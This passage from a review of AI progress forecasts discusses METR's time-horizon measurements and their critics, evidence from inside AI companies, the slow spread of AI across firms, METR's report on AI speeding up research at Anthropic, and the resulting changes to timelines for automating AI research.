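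Longer tasks would help but are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's November update added tasks that would take people much longer, but METR estimated how long.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same number wouldn't change the doubling time, but one that grew with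 the length of the task would. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the second kind, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

Increases in time horizon by the same multiple may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked, but this can't explain why horizons have kept growing since they passed half an hour.

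Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability*, that no scale of AI capability has units that always mean the same amount of improvement, whereas a degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Whether AI is improving exponentially therefore depends on which measure a forecaster picks, as was also true of aircraft. METR's measure at least has units that people can understand.

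### From test scores to work

People often mistake a time horizon for the length of job that an AI can take over. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's original tasks need answers a computer can mark and rarely involve working with others, using scarce resources carefully or avoiding serious mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is little evidence of reliability, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of current AI.

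Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their staff had given to AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He also used the models' general test scores to estimate the equivalent task lengths on METR's scale, which were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Naam also found that the length of tasks on which OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

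The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's figures for harder tasks. AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. Since the agents now do better on the longer tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long, the length of task they can complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in well under a year. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over to the agents as the models improved.

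Growth can be slow at an 80% success rate and fast at a 25% success rate. To succeed 80% of the time on short jobs, an agent has to avoid many small failures that have little to do with a job's length, such as misunderstanding what somebody wants. Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring model training, but in only 25% when writing the software that runs finished models for users.

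Judgment is harder still for the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results of METR's November update, which included tasks without a clear right answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics.

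Epoch AI, a research institute, also tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The six included the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than its scores have risen. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI, as measured by one Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. A time horizon that doubles every four months quadruples over the same period. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. These surveys count firms and don't measure how much each one uses AI, which is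 one reason revenue could exceed the forecasts while adoption rose slowly.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. They expect the last to be slow, as it was with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rearranged their factories around the motors. In medicine and other risky work, safety rules and the harm mistakes can do slow adoption further.

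The adoption figures are the best evidence for this view. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, also argues that a new record for autonomous work won't by itself persuade managers to hand over control. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

The best reply is that AI companies can be the first to use their own models. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the prices customers pay, up from $1,500 in September. In a company survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep the best programming agents. These users do not need to persuade a cautious manager or a regulator. If their work makes the next model better, AI could improve quickly before most of the economy has adopted the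 previous one.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds despite that reply. Faster research does not reorganize hospitals or determine who pays when an AI makes a mistake. But it makes low adoption outside the AI companies weak evidence about how capable the next models will be, much as the airlines' lack of interest in supersonic flight was no evidence about whether an aircraft could fly that fast.

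### The case for acceleration

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from an investigation at Anthropic. Four METR researchers worked there for 11 weeks, with access to staff and unreleased models. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

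METR estimated overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing used to train the models) was not the cause. In informal polls, staff who used the newest model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

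Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the report's main conclusions, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and finds the situation alarming, also wants far more concrete evidence made public.

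The published part is also open to doubt. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one such input, training compute, as an explanation. OpenAI researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mainly from people, though one credited an AI agent with suggesting important ideas.

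METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a small experiment. Researchers gave participants eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows that a newer model can save researchers a lot of time on at least one kind of AI research, but the experiment was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal. Because it compared one AI with another, it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

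The speed-up leads to runaway progress only if better models keep raising the pace of research faster than the remaining problems get harder. A single, permanent doubling of the pace would bring two years of progress, at the old rate, each year. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its researchers had little confidence in that conclusion and changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

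### The forecasts change again

METR's estimate surprised even forecasters who expected rapid progress. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project had been revising its dates all year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

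On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. That speed-up came five months earlier than in the scenario *AI 2027*, although test scores had risen later than the scenario predicted. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now all expect an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers some time in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

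When a forecaster's model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The low end of METR's range is an acceleration of 1.3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, it contributes 1.3^0.8, or 1.23 times, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected. At METR's central estimate of 2 times, AI contributes 2^0.8, or 1.74 times. The report is therefore consistent both with Greenblatt having been right and with his having been far too cautious, and most of the evidence that might show which is redacted.

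Other forecasters changed their estimates less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, still puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the same acceleration.
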